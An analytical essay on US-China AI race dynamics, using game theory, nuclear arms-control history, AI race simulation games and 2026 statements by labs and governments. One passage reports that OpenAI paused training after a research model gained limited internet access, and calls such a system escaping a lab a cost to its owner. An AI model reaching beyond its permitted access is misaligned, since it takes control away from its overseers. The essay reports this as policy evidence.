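Katzke and Futerman claim that a superintelligence project would fall outside the dead zone, because its huge data centres would make it stand out and inspectors could monitor it without learning much else.

The first part of this claim does badly on most of Vaynman and Volpe's tests. The project would use the same general-purpose chips that companies use to serve their customers, and switching the chips between the two uses would be fast, since it takes only a change of software. A government that wants superintelligence and a company that wants a better product would both train increasingly capable general-purpose models. The project's size is the best remaining sign of its purpose, but it is a weak one if companies build equally large data centres for commercial reasons. Even the developers may not know for certain what they are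 building, since they might set out to build a better assistant and end up with something far more capable than they expected.

The second part of the claim is stronger, and the history of nuclear energy suggests that it may matter more. Peaceful and military nuclear work are also hard to tell apart. In 1963 American intelligence analysts described the early stages of the plutonium route to a bomb as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". States still accepted intrusive inspections, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that they could because nuclear plants had few uses and were separate from everything else. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they mentioned no wider danger to the country's security. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

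Katzke and Futerman suggest that states keep their training chips separate from the chips that run military AI, which would put AI in a similar position. Inspectors might still struggle to tell a commercial training run from a step toward superintelligence, but they could enter the building without learning much about the army. Companies would still want to protect their trade secrets, as chemical manufacturers did when governments negotiated the 1993 ban on chemical weapons. Separation would also be expensive for companies, because they could no longer move chips freely between training new models and serving customers. Separation would become harder as armies and businesses came to rely on each new generation of models, because inspectors would be examining early versions of systems that both were about to use.

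Alternatively, an agreement could limit the size of all training runs, so that inspectors would not have to judge their purpose. Much safety research could continue under such a limit. At half an hour each, the 1,601 methods in the experiments by Chen and colleagues would have needed about 800 hours of training on one chip, or roughly a month, not counting the computing power used to run the agents and the tests. But Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when AI systems work for days at a time, and that researchers may need many long runs to study them. A limit high enough to allow all of that research would leave more room for racing. Negotiators would also have to lower the limit as better algorithms made small runs more powerful.

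### Safety work that rivals could share

Rivals may want to cooperate on safety, but some kinds of safety work would also help them race. Bucknall and colleagues warn that such cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. They examined four areas of research and judged that verification and shared protocols would be easier to cooperate on than the other two.

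| Area | What rivals might share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to prove how much computing power a training run used | A partner learns about sensitive hardware or plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident, or standards for safety plans | A state bends the standards to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Computing power and software tools for safety research | A partner uses them to build more capable systems |
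| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | A partner learns how to draw out those abilities, or uses the test scores to guide its own development |

Verification is relatively safe because it mostly confirms claims a developer has already made, rather than discovering anything new about a system. Bucknall and colleagues suggest doing it openly and rewarding anyone who finds a hidden flaw. Protocols are technically safer still, because they record what both sides already know. A shared definition of an incident would also fill the gap Berkowitz found in the new American-Chinese reporting channel.

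The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. A method for making AI systems obey their operators would be harder to separate from the systems, and it would also make them more useful.

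The payoffs give another reason to begin with verification. With the risk threshold again at about 9% (winning worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −10), two governments that each put the risk of catastrophe at 12% would keep an agreement if they trusted each other. If they then shared alignment research that cut the risk to 7%, the value of racing alone would rise from −0.32 to 0.23, and each would want to cheat. They could end up in a race worth −0.7 to each instead of an agreement worth 0 that they might have kept. If they were going to race anyway, the same research would help them both by raising the value of the race from −1.2 to −0.7. Verification research avoids this problem because it makes cheating easier to catch without making a race look safer.

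The subjects on which the two countries already agree may not be the best ones to share. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found considerable overlap in concerns about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems. They collected the documents in April 2024, and a significant part of their American evidence was an executive order by President Biden that his successor has since rescinded. Talks on these subjects could help officials get used to working together. But joint research on reliability would improve both countries' AI systems without showing either country whether the other was racing.

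## How states and companies have behaved

Most of the models treat a country as a single player, and Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on that player putting its own survival first. History only partly supports either assumption. Governments have knowingly taken large risks rather than give way to a rival, and the people inside them have often wanted different things.

### What shared fear produced in the nuclear age

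In June 1946, the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first and arrange the inspections afterwards. Either order would have left one side exposed, since the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs, or the Americans would have had to disarm before they could check on anyone else. The talks had produced no agreement by the end of the year.

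The Soviet offer to ban atomic bombs reveals little about which game Stalin was playing, because a country without a bomb would gain from a ban whatever it secretly intended. The early US-Soviet nuclear rivalry could have been a stag hunt that failed for lack of trust, since each side offered to do without the weapon if it could be sure of the other. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945.

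In 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who were advising the American government, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because the United States would probably detect a foreign test and already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. In the terms of the earlier models, they thought S, the payoff from holding back while the other side builds, was bearable. President Truman went ahead with the bomb in January 1950 without making the offer, so it is not known how Stalin would have responded.

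The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons despite their fear of nuclear war. The American stockpile grew from a handful of bombs in 1945 to more than 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet stockpile reached about 40,000 in the 1980s. But this is weak evidence about AI because, as Hunter Ash pointed out, a state can build nuclear weapons without using them.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. He still blockaded Cuba, although his defence secretary had told him that the Soviet missiles there did not change the strategic balance. This is hard to reconcile with a state putting survival above everything, unless Kennedy thought that giving way would bring a worse crisis later. He also promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, but kept the promise secret,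 partly because of how it would look to allies and voters.

The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments, and they set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow in June 1963. They later reached agreements on nuclear weapons themselves.

| Agreement | What the parties gave up | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests |
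| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Helping other countries to get nuclear weapons | The existing arsenals |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Additional missile launchers | Additional warheads on each missile |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide missile defences | A few local defences |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | Freedom from inspection |

Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, cites the Cold War as evidence that enemies can find shared interests, such as avoiding a nuclear launch through a misunderstanding, and thinks the safety of frontier AI is the equivalent today. The comparison is fair, but the nuclear agreements mostly covered peripheral parts of the competition. The first limit on testing came 18 years after 1945 and the first on missiles came after 27, and the number of warheads kept rising after both.

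Some of these agreements held for a long time. The three original parties to the test ban have not tested above ground since. The treaty on missile defences lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, and was arguably a real stag hunt. Each side could do without a shield if the other had none, but would have responded to a rival's shield by building its own and adding missiles. The treaty even survived a breach. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that the treaty did not allow. The United States protested for six years without leaving the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The delay did little harm because one radar could not decide a war. The parties to an AI agreement would have much less time to resolve a violation if a few months' lead could decide the outcome.

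The ban on biological weapons was less successful. President Nixon had given up the American programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries, because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for it. The Soviet Union signed the ban and secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet leadership continued the programme despite these deaths, but nobody thought anthrax would destroy the country. For the United States, the game was therefore closer to harmony, while the Soviet leadership behaved like a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

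The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that great powers usually fail to treat threats to humanity as security priorities, which he called "macrosecuritization failure". Securitization is the way leaders turn an issue into a matter of survival that justifies emergency measures, and "macro" means that everybody's survival is at stake. Great powers tend instead to see a dangerous technology as a threat from each other, and they respond to that kind of threat by getting more of the technology. If Sears was right, a government could accept every fact about loss of control and still race, because its officials would see the problem as a threat from a rival such as China or America. Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb fits this argument well. The treaty on missile defences fits it less well, but it left both sides exposed to each other's existing weapons and required little trust between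 them.

### What players do in a simulated race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about AI races, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then determines the results.

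Each team in the game has its own conditions for winning, but under some conditions every team loses. When a team builds the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe. Several teams often build it on the final turn. Each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to make them all lose. Each additional racer therefore adds to the shared danger, which should make holding back more attractive than in the LessWrong model.

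The players mostly raced. Companies stressed safety to governments and often neglected it in private. Teams stole each other's research, and most secretly broke rules while publicly denouncing others for doing the same. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty to pause capabilities work until the safety research is finished, then continues in secret. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Governments that negotiated tended to do so near the end, under time pressure. These talks usually failed, and defections from hastily drafted agreements often led to cyberattacks or fighting in the closing minutes.

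According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on treaties with strong verification, though even then the game usually ended with a dice roll.

In either game, a team could break a treaty in secret. It may want to exploit its rival's restraint, or it may assume that its rival is cheating too. Because moves are simultaneous and research is hidden, it can't find out in time whether that assumption is right. Cheating also becomes more tempting as the end of the game approaches, as it does in the models with many rounds.

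The exercise has several weaknesses as evidence about real governments. Its purpose is mainly to teach. The three facilitators helped to design it, decided what players' actions led to, and wrote the paper from their own recollections, with completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The game was designed so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, which partly explains the finding that companies race ahead. Most of the players knew more about AI than the general public, and many were working or training in the field. All five conference games took place at gatherings of the effective altruism community, which is unusually worried about AI. These players' decision to race anyway is striking, but losing control of an imaginary AI does a player no real harm, and racing may have been more fun.

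Running these games also made the facilitators more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Such an agreement would make losing more bearable, and so reduce the trust that each side needs. This is much the same remedy that follows from the arithmetic.

### The companies in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its conditions were that its peers around the world agree and that enforcement be possible. A player in a stag hunt would make this offer, but so might a company that expected the conditions never to be met. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026)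 points out that Anthropic had filed to go public only days before, and that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by saying how dangerous they are.

In late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

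Axios called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone might be safer if all slowed down together but any company that slowed alone would risk defeat. This again describes only the preference for racing alongside rivals over slowing alone (P over S), which is the same in both games. The signatories did not say whether a company would keep racing if it knew its rivals had stopped. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because he thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. That reason makes more sense in a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma played once, learning that your rivals are also worried gives you no reason to change your choice.

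Employees don't decide what their companies do, however, and most did not sign the open letter. thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and estimated that about 4% of employees at the companies counted had signed, and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The share was much higher among the best-known researchers. Signing also didn't commit anyone to stop work, because the letter only requested government research into tools.

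The heads of the companies went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing the rate at which AI improves so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He wrote that Anthropic had looked for a middle way between not building AI, which might leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, and building it recklessly fast. The company had hoped to start a "race to the top" in which companies competed on safety, but Amodei had concluded that this was not enough. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed within 24 hours.

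Connor Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would race even with that assurance, so if assurance is all Anthropic and OpenAI lack, they are in an assurance game.

Aumann's objection to promises applies to these statements, because a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, so they had a strong reason to avoid alarming investors. But shares in AI companies fell after the calls for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that safety concerns would delay his company's listing. The delay is a sacrifice if OpenAI could otherwise have listed on good terms, though it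 would reassure a rival only to the extent that having less money slowed OpenAI's research.

The leaders also asked for less than a halt. Connor Martin says companies talk about "pacing" rather than an indefinite pause because of a fatalistic belief in the industry that if a technology can be invented, somebody eventually will invent it. Pacing is closer to the agreement to go slowly in RAND's model, which requires less fear of catastrophe to sustain than a ban on building. But inspectors would find it harder to distinguish slow training from fast training than from no training at all.

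American law may prevent any such agreement. After Anthropic's June proposal, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might stop companies from coordinating a pause. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement among competitors. The subscribers have some reason for suspicion, since companies that spend enormous sums to keep up with each other could all save money by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, whether or not the products are dangerous. That agreement would create an ordinary cartel, which is a prisoner's dilemma because each member has a reason to cheat.

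The law can also turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma by itself. If a safe win is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −10, a company that fears a 10% risk of catastrophe would expect 0 from mutual restraint and −0.1 from racing alone. An expected legal penalty of more than 0.1 for coordinating with rivals would make racing alone the better choice. At a feared risk of 20%, the penalty would have to exceed 1.2. Companies therefore have a good reason to want the government to organise a slowdown, but they can also use the legal risk as a convenient excuse for not starting one.

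Two days after the subscribers sued, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. The company explained in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had done so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Altman had already said that the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios.

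Neither game explains why a company would stop while its rivals carried on, because in both games the best reply to racing is to race. A simpler explanation is that a system that escapes from a laboratory hurts its owner regardless of the race, through lawsuits, angry customers and action by regulators, so some precautions are worth taking whatever rivals do. The pause is good evidence that a company can stop quickly when it wants to, but it lasted only 11 days, so it is weak evidence that a company would give up a lead for months.

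### What the two presidents agreed

The American and Chinese governments announced in May that they would hold a dialogue on AI. On 20 September, four days before Xi Jinping's talks at the White House, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. He made the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan, in talks that did not cover American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

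The leaders of China and the US finished their talks without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The next day, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents, hold talks on AI in November and speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces (KSL, *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*).

A channel for incidents does not restrain either country, and both are better off with one even if they keep racing. The link between Washington and Moscow was similarly useful to both governments while they went on building missiles. The agreement therefore fits neither game. The channel could still help in a stag hunt by giving each side a better idea of what the other fears. But as late as 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according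 to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

On the day the two governments announced the channel, Donald Trump ruled out anything more. He told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead, by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that he did not want to open up American AI to a country that was behind. He was refusing to give up the lead, not asking for proof that China would slow down. Taken literally, his remarks mean that he preferred racing while China held back (T) to mutual restraint (R). That is the prisoner's dilemma, or deadlock if he also preferred a race between the two countries to mutual restraint.

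Roussel and colleagues' model implies that a country with a large lead should find it easiest to slow down, because it would probably still win. Trump drew the opposite conclusion. He may value the lead itself, as the states in Catalini and colleagues' model do, or he may think the danger is too small to justify giving up any of the lead. He was also speaking to American voters and bargaining with Xi over trade, so he might have started by saying he didn't need a deal even if he wanted one.

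In November, the United States pursued both AI talks with China and tighter chip controls. On the 10th, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). On the 16th, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres (AsiaOne). A new chip rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026).

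The meeting's most definite result on AI was the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. It extends a commitment from late 2024, when, as Werbach recounts, Xi and President Biden agreed that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. Bessent said that the new agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which seems about right. Each government has its own reasons to keep its officers in charge, so in peacetime the situation is close to a harmony game. In a war, a side might be tempted to break the promise if its weapons reacted faster without human approval, and the other side would have trouble proving the breach.

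In the same interview Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A government in a stag hunt might well give this defensive motive if it did not trust its rival. Limits on chips would also make sense in a stag hunt, since they reduce what the United States would lose if China cheated. But such a government would normally also offer to slow down if China verifiably did the same. Trump and Bessent made no such offer in these remarks, so the prisoner's dilemma better describes Washington's declared position at the end of November.

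China's conduct is as hard to classify as Xi's appeals for coordination on safety. AsiaOne quotes Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, as saying that China had learned not to keep its side of a promise all at once, and would do it "step by step". Shen was talking about the wider relationship, where China had made only a fraction of some of the farm purchases it had promised. Taking small steps limits the risk of cooperating with someone you don't trust, but it is also a sensible way to stall. Kuo Yu-jen, of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, thought Xi was stalling and wanted to "keep dragging things out and keep talking".

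### More than two players

The United States tightened its controls on chips in November for reasons that had little to do with estimates of the risk from AI. AsiaOne links the change to a spying scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, whose chief executive had been an ally of Trump's. Bessent also had to play down differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over how strict the controls should be, while members of Congress from both parties pressed for a harder line on China. An official in Beijing who tried to infer Washington's payoffs from its conduct that month would have learned little about how it viewed the risk of losing control of AI.

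Elections can change a country's payoffs. Werbach contrasts the Biden administration, which treated AI as a race that the United States could lead but not necessarily win, with Trump's, which treats it as a race to win. If the race has no finish, each country benefits from the other's restraint year after year, and both have a reason to deal with the dangers they share. If the winner takes everything, T, the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, is much higher. Werbach thinks China's government is closer to Biden's view, treating AI as a means to economic growth and national strength and showing less interest in artificial general intelligence. The American payoffs may therefore have changed in January 2025 from something like those of a stag hunt to something like those of a prisoner's dilemma, without any change in the technology.

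Chinese leaders also have to consider whether the next US president would keep an agreement. At a feared risk of 15%, with losing worth −1, each side had to be 57% confident of the other's restraint. Suppose Chinese leaders were 90% sure that the current president would keep the agreement and 60% sure that a successor would. They would be only 54% sure that it would last through both presidencies, which is below that threshold, so they would race. This calculation is too pessimistic if the successor withdrew openly, because China could then respond, as Russia could when the United States gave notice that it was leaving the treaty on missile defences. The greater danger is a successor who stays in the agreement but stops enforcing it.

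In games of Intelligence Rising, American elections often disrupted long-term plans, and governments that had acted firmly on AI early on sometimes lost interest later. Teams playing China were generally more consistent. But few of the games took place outside Britain, the United States and Europe, so their consistency may reflect how Western players imagine the Chinese government more than how it works.

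American states also regulate frontier AI. In September the sponsors of three state laws described that summer's incidents as a warning shot, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). State laws can make American companies more careful even if the president wants them to race. But they don't slow Chinese companies, so a president who sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma will regard them as a unilateral concession.

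The companies have interests that their governments don't share. A country might lose little if one of its companies fell behind another, but the company could be ruined. Rules that apply to every American company could remove the fear of losing to a domestic rival, but not the fear of losing to China, which Axios gives as a main reason why American companies and policymakers resist slowing down. A treaty with China, meanwhile, would not stop two companies in California from racing each other up to whatever limit it set. In the simulations, governments usually had to impose cooperation, either by partnering with companies or by taking them over.

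Countries other than the two leaders matter even if they are far behind. France and China refused to sign the test ban of 1963 and kept testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The superpowers could tolerate this because neither country threatened to overtake them. Countries outside an AI agreement may be harder to tolerate, because developers can give AI models away. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, and Axios reports fears that such models are closing the gap and moving advanced capabilities beyond any one government's control. If so, a pause by the two leading countries would last only until somebody else caught up. Werbach also doubts that those two countries will necessarily remain the only leaders.

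Additional countries can make an agreement easier to keep. The Netherlands and Taiwan control steps in advanced chip production that neither superpower can yet do without. If they joined, they could help count the chips and refuse to supply any country that cheats.
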